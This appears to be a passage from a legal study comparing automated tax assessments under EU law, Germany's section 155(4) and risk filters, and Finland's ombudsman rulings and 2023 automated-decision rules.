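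That law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it postponed the duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted to link the date to the availability of technical standards, but the European Parliament insisted on a fixed date. The delay does not affect systems that only assess tax, because these duties never applied to them. A tax authority that uses AI to reclaim benefits now has until December 2027 to comply.

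Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed. The Commission proposed to rewrite it, and AK Europa objected that this would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, the proposal could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the amendment. The Commission's version would have changed little for tax authorities, because it kept authorisation by law, with safeguards, as a separate ground for automated decisions.

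The bill is still some way from adoption. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February, and only then can the two negotiate a final text. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition appeal of 19 November, urges legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification.

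### Does EU law forbid fully automated tax decisions?

Some lawyers think EU law contains a general principle that a human must take part in every decision. Parona's answer to the Lupin case is based on such a "principle of human intervention". Stefano D'Ancona, the Italian contributor to the same comparison, cites Italy's highest administrative court, which relies on Article 22 to require human input that can check an automated decision.

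This reading gives too little weight to the exception for decisions authorised by law. Parona mentions no such law in the scenario. The data protection rules for EU bodies contain the same exception as the GDPR, so a law with proper safeguards could change the answer. The Italian requirement goes further than the text of Article 22, though a member state may require more of its own authorities. Recital 71 would make little sense if EU law prohibited all automated tax decisions.

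It is therefore more accurate to say that EU law permits fully automated tax decisions about individuals on two conditions. A legislature must have approved the practice, and an official must be available to anyone who asks for one. Article 22 does not require an authorising law for automated decisions about companies. EU law does not require an official to examine each assessment before the authority issues it in either case.

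Peeters is right, however, that the rules are not clear enough for taxpayers. The GDPR does not settle whether a general clause in a tax code is enough authorisation or whether the law must specify which taxes and decisions software may handle. It also leaves open whether the authority may collect the tax while a taxpayer waits for an official to review the decision. The Kamino ruling suggests that it must be possible to suspend collection, but the ruling concerns customs duties and does not extend to a purely national income tax.

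It is also uncertain whether software could conduct the hearing. In Sopropé, the Court held that an authority must consider a trader's comments with all the attention they require. Owens and colleagues describe a related rule in the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, under which nobody should be subject to a significant automated decision unless their views are considered. Neither rule expressly requires a human to read the comments. The GDPR probably does require this for individuals who ask for it, but a company disputing a VAT demand has no such right. If a language model read the company's reply and changed the demand where the reply justified it, a court would have to decide whether the authority had heard the company.

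## Germany: tax assessments issued without an official

Since 1 January 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments that no official has examined. Parliament created this power in July 2016 by adding a fourth paragraph to section 155 of the Fiscal Code, the statute on tax procedure. Article 22 of the GDPR requires this kind of authorising law, although the paragraph took effect before the GDPR applied.

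A computer program already produced motor vehicle tax notices before the reform. But German law normally treats a formal decision as the expression of an official's will, and a notice that no official had approved was hard to reconcile with that idea. Brandt (2016), a judge at the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, advised parliament on the reform bill in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung durch den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*. He explained that the reform would dispense with the official's will in cases where there was no reason for a person to take part.

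### What section 155(4) allows

*The Fiscal Code of Germany*, in its English text, allows a tax office to use software alone to make, correct, amend or cancel an assessment (section 155(4)). Software may also credit the tax that an employer has withheld and add standard provisos that a finance ministry has ordered for all cases. For example, the ministry can order tax offices to make every notice on a disputed point provisional until the Federal Fiscal Court has ruled on it.

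The tax authority cannot issue an assessment without an official if the case gives reason for one to handle it personally. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, identify three ways this happens. The authority's risk management system, a program that looks for signs of error, may flag the return. A random draw may select it, or the taxpayer may ask for an official in a free-text field provided on the return for this purpose.

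The free-text field is for information that does not fit the boxes on the form, such as an unusual reason for keeping a second home. Any entry there is grounds for an official to handle the case. In *Steuer 4.0*, Kube (2021), a tax lawyer at Heidelberg University, concludes that taxpayers can force a human to deal with their return, and thinks that this alone probably means the procedure satisfies Article 22.

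The draft of section 155(4) that Brandt quoted in April 2016 did not mention the field for taxpayers' remarks. He pointed out that software could then ignore remarks it was unable to process, yet the law would treat the tax office as knowing them because the taxpayer had sent them. Neither side could later use them as new facts to reopen the assessment, and the taxpayer would have to object or apply for a change. The enacted version sends such remarks to a person before the office decides, which avoids most of this problem.

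One weakness of the free-text field is that taxpayers must fill it in before they know whether software will decide their case. Kube notes that the notice does not have to tell them afterwards. In January 2026, the finance ministry of Baden-Württemberg, one of the 16 federal states that run the tax offices, answered questions from state legislators. According to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), taxpayers learn about automated processing from a general data protection notice on the tax offices' websites. The legislators also asked whether taxpayers could get a person to intervene. The ministry replied that rights such as access and objection were protected but did not mention the free-text field, so this safeguard is probably not well known to taxpayers.

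Some decisions are unsuitable for software even though section 155(4) does not expressly exclude them. When a tax office cannot determine someone's income, the Fiscal Code requires it to estimate the income, taking every relevant circumstance into account. The office may also reduce a tax that would be inequitable in the individual case. An official must therefore still decide cases like that of the restaurant owner with unexplained deposits.

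### Section 35a and the exclusion of discretion

Outside tax and social benefits, German authorities mostly follow the Administrative Procedure Act or similar state laws. Section 35a, which parliament added to that act in the same reform, is stricter than the tax rule. Software may issue a decision only if a specific law permits it. The authority must also have no discretion and no margin of appreciation, which is latitude in applying a vague legal term that courts can only partly review. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found few uses so far, among them broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

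Section 155(4) contains no such exclusion. Kube reads it as permitting automated discretionary decisions, but adds that discretion is rare in assessing tax and that the federal government expects an official to exercise it.

Discretion is an imperfect test of what software can decide. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the term "prevailing public interest". A decision that depends on it may leave the authority no discretion, because a court can fully review the answer, but an algorithm cannot reliably find that answer. Conversely, where officials do have discretion, internal guidelines may bind them so tightly that only one outcome remains, which a program could then produce. The tax rule depends on whether a case gives cause for an official to handle it, so its scope can change as software improves.

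Section 155(4) also gives the administration more power than section 35a does. Under section 35a, the legislature chooses which kinds of decision software may issue. For tax assessments, the legislature has approved automation in general through section 155(4), and the administration designs the program that determines which returns an official examines.

The two rules also differ in the consequences of a mistake. An automated decision that breaches section 35a is unlawful but usually not void, and the breach may be irrelevant if it did not affect the result. If software exercised discretion, the decision may be void. The question is narrower for a tax notice that should have gone to an official, because the taxpayer can object and have the amount itself re-examined.

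Older parts of the Administrative Procedure Act are less protective. Since 1976, the Act has let authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, and omit reasons if the circumstances make them unnecessary. These exceptions date from a time when it was difficult to collect a person's comments and print an explanation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that legislators should revise them, since modern software can easily do both.

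### One return from filing to objection

Suppose a nurse in Stuttgart works for one hospital and files her income tax return electronically. The hospital has already reported her wages and the tax it withheld, and her insurers have reported her contributions. She adds her travel costs and 900 euros for a training course, and leaves the free-text field empty.

The risk management system first checks the nurse's risk class, which depends partly on her tax history. According to Kube, returns from high-risk taxpayers always go to an official, medium-risk returns pass through the regular filter, and low-risk returns pass through a coarser one. The nurse is low-risk, so the coarser filter compares her figures with set limits and with other data. If the limit for training costs were 2,000 euros and she had claimed 2,600, the filter would send her return to an official with a note on what to check.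 The official might ask for the receipt and then accept or reject the cost.

Her 900 euros are under the limit, the random draw does not select her, and no official picks out her return by hand. The computer centre calculates her tax and produces the notice, and the law treats the decision as complete at that moment. The timing matters because facts the office learns later can justify raising or lowering her tax. If it discovers a second job a week later, for example, it can reopen the assessment.

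The notice must state the kind and amount of tax, who owes it, and how, where and by when the taxpayer can object. Suppose she now sees that she typed 900 euros for a course that cost 1,900. Section 173a, added by the reform, lets the office correct a taxpayer's typing and arithmetic errors. Brandt criticised the draft because it did not cover entries the taxpayer had forgotten to make. An official might have noticed a course certificate without a matching claim, but the software would not have checked for this.

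She can also object within a month by ordinary email, without a signature. Section 155(4) covers making and changing assessments but does not list rejecting an objection, so unless the office grants hers, an official should deal with it and may be the first person to look at her return.

### The conditions on the risk filter

Tax offices used filters long before the reform. *Automatic Data (Further) Processing by the German Tax Administration* (Schmidt, 2021) describes how they once chose returns for close checking mainly by the amount of money involved. From 2007 the states and the federal government developed common software that selects returns by how much they need checking. A 2008 law let the finance ministry set the risk criteria by regulation, and the ministry drafted a regulation in August 2011. Critics attacked the draft and the ministry never adopted it, but several of its rules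 reappeared in 2016 as section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code.

Section 88(5) sets four minimum conditions:

1. A random draw must send a sufficient number of cases to officials.
2. Officials must actually check the cases that the system flags.
3. Officials must be able to select other cases themselves.
4. The administration must regularly review whether the system works.

The statute does not say how many random checks are enough. Kube puts the share of cases checked at random at 2–3%, and reports that Rhineland-Palatinate reduced it to 2%. Regular review also needs staff and tools. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025) contains the Berlin government's list of software that it had received but not yet introduced. One item is a module for analysing the filter's automation rate, which Berlin had put off because it lacked staff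 and had more urgent work. Berlin may review the filter in other ways, but the delay does not suggest that review is a high priority.

Section 88(5) also forbids publishing details of the system if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If taxpayers knew that the limit for training costs was 2,000 euros, some would claim 1,990 euros regardless of what they had spent.

The secrecy works better against individuals than against professionals. Kube points out that a large tax advice firm can work out the limits by comparing which of its clients' returns the tax office queries. Its clients then have an advantage over people who file alone. The administration can respond by changing the limits often.

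Kube does not think secrecy weakens the courts, because a judge decides on the law and the facts of the case and does not need to know why the office selected it. This is convincing when the nurse complains that her own tax is too high, but less so when the complaint is that the office hardly checks other people, because the evidence is in the secret settings. Brandt reports that German judges' associations raised a similar concern about secret instructions that limit investigations. A taxpayer who does not know that such an instruction exists has no reason to challenge it.

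### Fixed rules or machine learning

Because the details are secret, scholars have disagreed about what kind of software the filter is. Braun Binder (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, presumes it uses artificial intelligence and warns of legal problems if it uses machine learning. Kube describes a rule-based check that compares amounts with set limits, combined with the three risk classes. Neither part requires machine learning, and officials do some of the sorting by hand.

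The best evidence supports Kube. In the answer published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the finance ministry states that it uses no AI in the automated processing of returns. The legislators had asked because they understood the finance minister to have said that AI systems handled 18% of income tax returns. The ministry explained that 18% was the share of fully automated cases and that the risk management system had cleared them without AI. Its AI applications help staff with research, summaries and translations of public information. The states develop much of their tax software together, so the answer is also good evidence about the basic filter in other states.

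From 2007, the German tax administration tested two neural networks on VAT, one to choose whom to audit and the other to detect fraud, without significant success. A separate system for selecting businesses for audit apparently uses a scoring algorithm. When members of parliament asked about it in 2021, the federal government answered that it did not know the details.

In May 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, became the first to add AI to the income tax filter. The basic filter has therefore used fixed rules, which the state has begun to supplement with a model that recognises patterns.

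### What a filter catches and what it misses

Even a useful filter can miss many errors. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 tax returns are wrong. If the filter flags 10,000 returns, including 3,000 of the wrong ones, it misses the other 2,000.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for an official | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Passed without an official | 2,000 | 88,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

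Of the flagged returns, 30% are wrong, compared with 5% of all returns, so officials find six times as many wrong returns as they would by checking the same number at random. The filter catches 60% of the wrong returns, and the other 2,000 pass without an official checking them.

At 20 minutes a file, officials need about 3,300 hours to check only the flagged returns, compared with about 33,000 hours to check them all. If they divided 3,300 hours equally among all the returns, each would get two minutes.

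The random draw lets the authority estimate how many wrong returns passed the filter, which is 2,000 in this example. If officials thoroughly check 2% of the returns that passed, or 1,800 files, they should find about 40 errors. Correcting these barely reduces the number missed, but finding them shows that about 2.2% of the 90,000 passed returns are wrong, or about 2,000. Because of chance, a sample of this size would usually give an estimate between about 1,400 and 2,600. Without the sample, the authority would know only how often its flags were right, and a filter with accurate flags can still miss most errors.

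The calculation optimistically assumes that officials find every error in the files they receive. Kube reports that the state audit court in Rhineland-Palatinate found an error rate of 60%, and links this to a filter that flagged so many cases that officials checked them only superficially. Sending more returns to officials can therefore make the checking worse. Kube's slides do not define what counted as an error, so the figure does not apply directly to this example. But if officials overlooked the problem in 60% of the 3,000 wrong returns they received, another 1,800 errors would survive, almost as many as the filter missed.

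The filter is less likely to catch errors that cost the taxpayer money. Kube says it is meant to direct officials to the cases with the greatest danger of lost tax. A nurse who forgets to claim 600 euros in expenses creates no such danger, and a limit on high claims will not flag her return. Yet the duty to establish the facts applies in both directions. As Brandt puts it, the state should receive what it is due, no less but also no more. A filter designed mainly to find lost revenue leaves taxpayers largely responsible for making sure they do not overpay.

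### Equal taxation and the time available to check

The constitutional objection to the reform concerns equality. In a 1991 judgment on the taxation of interest, the Federal Constitutional Court held that taxpayers must bear an equal burden in fact as well as in law. If a tax depends on honest declarations and the rules prevent the authorities from checking them properly, only honest people pay. German lawyers call this a structural enforcement deficit, and it can make the tax itself unconstitutional. Brandt concludes that rules which exclude or restrict checking without regard to the individual case are incompatible with the constitution.

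He did not oppose automation as such. Since the 1950s the Federal Fiscal Court has let tax offices accept a return as correct unless there are reasons to doubt it, so they do not have to search every return for unlikely errors. In his view, this case law already allowed software to process simple returns, and parliament had no need to weaken the duty to investigate.

Brandt objected to the rule that the administration should consider cost-effectiveness when it uses the filter. Read literally, the rule could let an office ignore an obvious doubt because pursuing it would cost too much. He also cited the Federal Court of Audit, which had found that tax administrations tended to set their filters more by the staff they had than by the risk of the returns. An office that is ten officials short can clear its backlog by making its filter coarser. Brandt added that there is no rule of experience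 that small taxpayers file more accurate returns than large ones.

He also wanted parliament to set at least the outlines of the risk criteria. For example, a tax office might treat the use of a tax adviser as a sign of reliability, or it might search all of an adviser's cases for aggressive tax planning and hold the result against every client. The adviser would then have to consider how each dispute with the office could affect the clients' risk class. Parliament kept the rule on economy and left the criteria to the administration.

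Before the reform, officials often had less than 20 minutes for an employee's return, according to Kube. In that time an official can compare a few figures and perhaps query one receipt. Giving every return the same brief check is equal in form, but it misses errors that take an hour to find. A filter applies the same tests to every return in a risk class and leaves officials more time for the doubtful ones. Kube therefore regards it as a way to preserve the duty to investigate when offices handle millions of cases, as long as the chance of a check does not become too small. Schmidt adds that the conditions in section 88(5) answer earlier constitutional doubts, which arose because no statute set minimum requirements for the filters.

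The supporters have the better argument on whether an official must see every return. The constitution, as the court interprets it, requires effective checking, which two minutes of human attention per file would not provide. Brandt's point about control of the filter is harder to answer. An outsider cannot tell whether a return passed because it was low-risk or because the office was short of staff, and tax offices are still under staffing pressure. Federal government figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025) show about 6,900 unfilled posts in tax offices in 2024. Publishing the error rate from the random checks would allow parliament to see whether enforcement was equal without revealing any of the limits.

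### How many assessments software issues

Despite the broad power in section 155(4), officials still take part in most income tax cases. In 2024, the latest year with a national figure, 16.7% of cases were fully automated.

| Share of income tax cases that were fully automated | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Baden-Württemberg | 12.6% | 12.9% | 15.9% | 18% |
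| Berlin | 20.2% | 21.4% | 25.3% | – |

The national figures come from the Deutscher Bundestag answer, the Berlin figures from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, and the Baden-Württemberg figures up to 2024 from Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). Baden-Württemberg completed about 4.7 million income tax cases in 2024, so its software issued roughly 750,000 assessments without an official.

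Berlin's share of fully automated assessments was already 4.35% in 2016, the year before section 155(4) took effect, which suggests that the reform partly gave a legal basis to an existing practice. The share also differs widely among the city's ordinary tax offices, though they apply the same law. In 2024 it was 19.8% in Zehlendorf and 32.9% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf. The mix of taxpayers probably explains much of this gap. Kube notes that fixed limits suit wages and pensions better than business profits, because wages and pensions vary less. At the new office for international cases, the share was 0.3%.

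New tax laws also slow automation. Berlin listed more than two dozen since 2016 that had at least temporarily caused extra manual work, including tax relief for energy-saving renovations and for research. It had not measured how any of them affected the automated share. Some obstacles are basic technical limits. In 2020, for example, the filter for income tax could handle only seven rental properties per taxpayer.

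Automation accounts for only a small part of the recent gain in speed. In Baden-Württemberg, the average time to complete an income tax case fell from 63 days in 2023 to 50 in 2024, while the automated share rose by three percentage points. Even if the additional automated cases had taken no time, the average would have fallen by only about two days. The rest of the drop must have other causes, which may include officials having more time for the remaining files.

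### Pilots in 2025 and 2026

North Rhine-Westphalia hopes to use an AI module to issue a larger share of tax assessments automatically. PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025) describes the module as an addition to the existing risk management system. The module started in four tax offices in May 2025, and four more joined in October. According to IWW's *KI in der Steuerveranlagung*, it recognises patterns and identifies returns that can be processed automatically because they do not need checking. The state is targeting simple employee cases to free its officials for complex ones.

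In the example above, such a module might release 5,000 of the 10,000 flagged returns. If 200 of those were wrong, officials would have half as many files to review, and 56% of those files would contain an error, up from 30%. The number of wrong returns that no official reviews would rise from 2,000 to 2,200. This is probably worthwhile if officials use the saved time well. The model would not calculate anyone's tax, so taxpayers whose returns it released would still receive notices based on fixed rules. However, a learned model may miss a whole type of error, which could make enforcement unequal, and only random checks of the released returns would reveal it.

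Other states are automating tax returns. In August 2025 Hesse began a pilot in Kassel called "Die Steuer macht jetzt das Amt" ("The tax office now does the taxes"). Particle.news' *Hesse Launches Kassel Pilot for Automated Prefilled Tax Returns* reports that the office planned to send proposed assessments, calculated from data from employers and insurers, to about 6,000 people who had missed the filing deadline. Recipients had four weeks to accept or correct a proposal before it became an official notice, and still had to file a return if the proposal omitted income.

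Pappelbaum (2025) reports in *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* that the VLH, a taxpayers' assistance association, supported the idea but warned of possible disadvantages for taxpayers. A proposal based only on reported data may set the nurse's tax too high, because the office does not know what she paid for her course unless she tells it. Someone who ignored the letter in Kassel would have received such an assessment without making a declaration. This may still be milder than the usual consequence of failing to file, which is an estimate.

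In spring 2026, Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia joined Hesse in a larger pilot. By July, about 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein had left their tax return to the tax office, according to Moschinski's *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung* (2026). A smartphone version of the simplified return followed on 1 July, at first for single people without children, according to the Bavarian finance ministry, cited in dpa-AFX's *Steuererklärung per 'One Click' geht am 1. Juli an den Start* (2026).

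The larger pilot also no longer treats silence as agreement. The office's draft becomes final only if the recipient accepts it by QR code or on a reply form, according to Particle.news' *Five German States Expand Tax-Office-Prepared Returns to About 500,000 People*. Self-employed people and landlords cannot yet take part. For everyone else, the taxpayer may now be the only person who looks at the figures before the assessment, and she can compare them with receipts the office has never seen.

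## Finland: automation allowed only where the rules leave no judgment

Finland automates a far larger share of its tax decisions than Germany, and for years it did so without a statute like section 155(4). According to the Finnish Government's 2022 bill on automated tax and customs decisions, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, the Tax Administration makes more than 16 million tax decisions a year. Software alone makes about 5 million of the 5.5 million individual income tax assessments, or roughly 90%, compared with 16.7% in Germany in 2024. It also makes about 430,000 of the 490,000 company assessments.

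The method resembles the German filter, with fixed rules that pick out returns for officials. The Tax Administration introduced it in stages from 2005.

### The ruling of November 2019

Complaints led Maija Sakslin, a deputy of the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises whether authorities obey the law, to investigate the procedure. Suksi's *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt* describes two of the incidents. In one, the software found a contradiction about which type of tax a taxpayer had declared. When several automatic requests for an explanation did not clear it up, the software issued an assessment with a 20% surcharge for tax the person had already paid. The taxpayer had to object to get it removed. In the other, the software sent groundless letters to 11,000 farmers and other primary producers, threatening them with estimated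 assessments and surcharges, though none of them had to pay.

The software could also handle a case from start to finish, including the hearing, the decision and the collection, without any official taking part. According to the ombudsman's annual report for 2019, published by the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta), the software sent about 300,000 reminders a year about missing returns and issued more than 112,000 estimated assessments, with surcharges of 25% of the estimated tax. In Germany, an official has to make such estimates.

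On 20 November 2019, in case EOAK/3379/2018, Sakslin ruled that the procedure was unlawful. Her main objection was that no precise statute allowed it. Under the Finnish constitution, every exercise of public power needs a basis in law. The finance ministry and the Tax Administration relied on a provision about examining returns, which requires the authority to consider the nature of the case, equal treatment and the needs of tax control. Sakslin answered that this provision governs how the authority investigates, not how it decides. A proper statute would define how the authority selects cases for automation and publishes its algorithms in a form ordinary people can understand.

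She also found that no official could be identified as responsible. Finnish officials can be personally liable for their official acts, in damages and under criminal law. The Tax Administration had "process owners", but its internal rules described their tasks so generally that nobody could tell what each of them was responsible for. Criminal liability in particular requires a precise legal basis, which an internal job description does not provide.

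Her remaining objection was that the Tax Administration did not tell taxpayers openly that software had decided their case, so they could not judge whether the procedure was correct or what help to ask for. Letters gave a general telephone number, and the staff who answered it had taken no part in the decision.

Sakslin found the procedure unlawful in two related rulings. In one case, a company had filed its annual return in the wrong format and explained why. The software imposed a fee of 100 euros, and the decision did not show whether the Tax Administration had considered the explanation. In the other, the software cancelled a company's payment plan and issued a notice that the debt would go to the enforcement authority, although the company had no overdue tax and a statement from the same authority showed that it had paid.

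These two decisions would have been bad administration under any statute. The objection about the missing statute applies equally to the millions of assessments that were correct. Parliament could resolve this objection by passing a law, so it does not imply that an official should have looked at those assessments.

The ruling did not end the use of the software, because the ombudsman cannot change an authority's decisions. In 2021 the Tax Administration still issued nearly 300,000 late-filing fees, almost all of them automatically.

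### The committee that wanted a general law

Sakslin relied heavily on Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, whose reading of the constitution is authoritative in Finland. The committee had already worried about decisions made by code in 2016, when the government planned to choose 2,000 people at random for a basic income experiment. It insisted that a statute, not only a computer program, set out the grounds for the selection. Parliament then required the benefits agency, Kela, to publish the code beforehand.

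In 2018 and 2019 the committee examined several bills that would have let individual authorities automate decisions. It concluded that general administrative law left questions about automation open, including who was liable and how the public could see the algorithms. It asked the government to prepare general legislation without delay and, in the meantime, to stop proposing separate rules for each branch of the administration.

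In 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, Finland's other supervisor of legality, found that Kela's automated decisions also lacked a legal basis. As with tax, this was a defect in itself, even though he did not suspect Kela of failing to protect its customers' rights.

Parliament approved the general legislation on 23 February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May, according to *Automated decision-making*, a notice from the pension insurer Varma. The legislation added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act and rules on automated processes to the Information Management Act. The Finnish Government's bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, was also meant to provide the authorisation that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

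### What the 2023 rules require

*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), the act amending Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, defines an automated decision as one that ends a case without a natural person checking and approving it. Section 53e allows software to decide a case that contains nothing the authority has judged in advance to need individual consideration, or a case in which an official has already assessed any such matters. An official can therefore decide whether a travel expense was necessary, and software can then calculate the tax and issue the assessment.

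This test differs from the exclusion of discretion in Germany's section 35a, because a case can need individual consideration even when the law leaves the authority no discretion.

The authority must write processing rules in advance and derive them from the applicable law. The software uses these rules to sort cases as well as decide them. For example, a rule can send a return with two conflicting wage figures to an official.

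The same requirement excludes machine-learned models from making the decision, because a model derives its behaviour from old cases rather than from the statute. France has a constitutional limit on algorithms that revise their own rules, but the Finnish requirement seems to go further, since it would exclude even a model that its developers froze after training. It probably also prevents a model from choosing which returns can bypass officials, which the AI module in North Rhine-Westphalia does. A written rule such as "release every return with a risk score below 0.1" would probably not comply, because the reasons for releasing a particular return would still be hidden in the model.

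An official may still use a model to help make a decision. Traficom, the transport agency that collects vehicle taxes, says that it does not use learning AI in automated decisions and that an official decides any matter needing individual assessment.

If the decision concerns a natural person, that person must be able to contest the whole decision free of charge, through an objection or an equivalent request to the authority. This condition does not apply when the software grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected. Under the general rules, software may not decide the objection. Hallinto-oikeus (2022), an administrative court that commented on the bill, supported this limit on the ground that automation is unsuited to appeals. Like the GDPR, the guarantee covers individuals, but Finnish tax law also lets companies object.

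The authority must tell the person that the decision was automated. Sakslin had criticised the decision on the 100-euro fee partly because it did not name a contact person. Parliament responded to that part of the ombudsman's criticism by exempting automated decisions from the requirement to name one, in the text it adopted (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*).

Authorities are now responsible mainly for the automated system. Under the Information Management Act, an authority must document how it developed an automated process, test its quality, monitor it in use, make a formal decision to introduce it and inform the public about it. The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) explains on its page *Automated decision-making* that it adopts a separate decision for each kind of matter it automates, stating the grounds and the applicable laws.

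This largely answers Sakslin's objection about responsibility. No official makes the individual assessment, but the records should show who approved the rule that produced it. It is less clear what that official would be liable for if they tested the rule properly and it still failed in an unforeseen case.

### A late-payment surcharge and a request to waive it

Suppose a carpenter pays 2,000 euros of VAT 20 days late, and the law sets a surcharge of 10% a year. The surcharge is about 11 euros. It depends only on the amount, the rate and two dates, so software can impose it under section 53e.

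The dates may still be wrong. The carpenter may have paid on time but used the wrong reference number, leaving the money unallocated in the authority's accounts. A well-designed rule would look for such payments first and send doubtful ones to an official. The company whose payment plan the software cancelled had unused payments and refunds on its account.

Reforms over the preceding years had already made Finland's penalties easier to automate by making them more uniform and reducing the room for officials' judgment. The Finnish Government explains that officials do not normally have to assess fault before the authority imposes a late-filing fee. The rules therefore leave no room for judgment partly because the legislature removed it. Removing judgment is harmless for an 11-euro surcharge, but large penalties could be disproportionate if the legislature fixed them by formula to make them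 easy to automate.

Suppose the carpenter asks the authority to waive the surcharge because he was in hospital. The software has no record of his illness, and even with a medical certificate, someone would have to judge whether he was too ill to pay, whether he could have paid earlier and whether anyone else could have paid for him. An official should therefore assess the excuse. If the official accepts it, software can cancel the surcharge and send the notice.

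Officials made a considerable difference in the closest real cases, requests to remove late-filing fees on VAT and other taxes that taxpayers calculate themselves. In 2019 they decided about 3,800 requests and granted about 1,400 in full or in part. In 2021 they decided about 1,700 and granted about 400. Between January 2021 and February 2022, they also granted 319 of 548 requests concerning late reports to the income register, which collects employers' wage data. The figures do not show how many of these requests involved illness.

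These requests are also rare. The Tax Administration imposed about 210,000 late-filing fees on self-assessed taxes in 2021, and fewer than one in a hundred led to a request, even allowing for some requests that concerned earlier fees. Some of the people who paid without making a request probably had good excuses too.

Illness is also one of the grounds on which a taxpayer can get more time to pay, and these requests do not always need an official. In 2019 the Tax Administration granted about 46,000 payment plans and refused about 1,100, and software handled nearly half of them entirely. It checked for obstacles, such as missing returns or tax debts already with the enforcement authority, and did not have to judge how ill anyone was. An authority can be more generous with payment plans than with waivers because it still expects to receive the money.

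### Who makes the judgment when software decides

Critics such as Ferrari Zumbini object that written rules only move judgment to the people who design the system. For example, if the legislature allowed it, the authority could have software waive any first surcharge below 50 euros when the taxpayer reports an illness. The carpenter would no longer need an official, but the system's designers would have decided for every taxpayer that catching false excuses is worth the trouble only when the surcharge is 50 euros or more.

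Under section 53e, the authority itself judges beforehand which circumstances need individual consideration, so it partly decides what is left to officials. Sakslin criticised a similar approach in *Lausunto* (2022), a statement on the draft tax bill from Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia. The draft would have let software impose penalties, and in her view its wording was so open that it also covered cases requiring discretion. The authority's instructions might narrow this in practice, but she insisted that the statute itself define what software may decide.

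Her other, more specific example concerned requests to suspend enforcement, which taxpayers can make when they object. The draft would have let software refuse such a request, and its explanatory text gave the examples of a person who had already paid the tax or had no objection pending. In 2021 software refused about 2,000 requests on these two grounds. Sakslin did not dispute the examples themselves, but wanted the statute to list every permitted ground for refusal. This is a modest demand, since the grounds are few and the Tax Administration already had to write them into its software.

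The best reply to the critics is that officials also follow rules, many of them unwritten. One official may routinely accept a hospital stay as an excuse, while a colleague expects the patient's spouse to have paid. Nobody outside the office can easily discover either habit. Once a rule is documented, an auditor can read it, the ombudsman can criticise it, and the authority can correct it for everyone. The faulty rule that sent letters to 11,000 primary producers did more damage than any single official could have, but the error was easier to detect than 11,000 separate misjudgments would have been.

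This reply works better for supervisors than for taxpayers, because the carpenter can challenge a rule only if he knows it affected him. Even supervisors need a reason to examine a rule. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko studied the statements organisations submitted while the government was drafting the general legislation. They criticise digital administration for turning citizens into its quality controllers, according to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*. The late-filing fees show why citizens are a poor check on the rules. If fewer than 1% of people ask for a fee to be removed, a bad rule can stay in use for years.

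The objection therefore shows that someone must check the rules independently of complaints, but not that an official must decide every case. It is strongest where a statute requires the authority to consider a person's circumstances and the system's designers use a fixed limit instead, because they have then changed the law without a vote in parliament.

### Objections decided by software

The tax bill, which the government intended to take effect on 1 January 2024, relaxed the general ban on automating objections. Taxpayers filed about 124,000 objections in 2021, and officials were slow to decide them. Of the personal income tax objections decided in early 2022, 39% had taken more than six months.

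Many of these objections involve no real dispute. For example, a taxpayer who forgot to claim travel costs may first claim them in an objection. The Tax Administration then treats the claim as if it had been in the return and issues a supplementary assessment. By March 2022 it had issued about 27,000 of these for the 2018 tax year, about 6,000 of them automatically, in each case following the taxpayer's own figures. The bill extended automation to objections that the Tax Administration grants in full and to some cases in which it cancels an assessment and makes a new one. A human adjustment board would still decide any objection that the Tax Administration did not fully accept.

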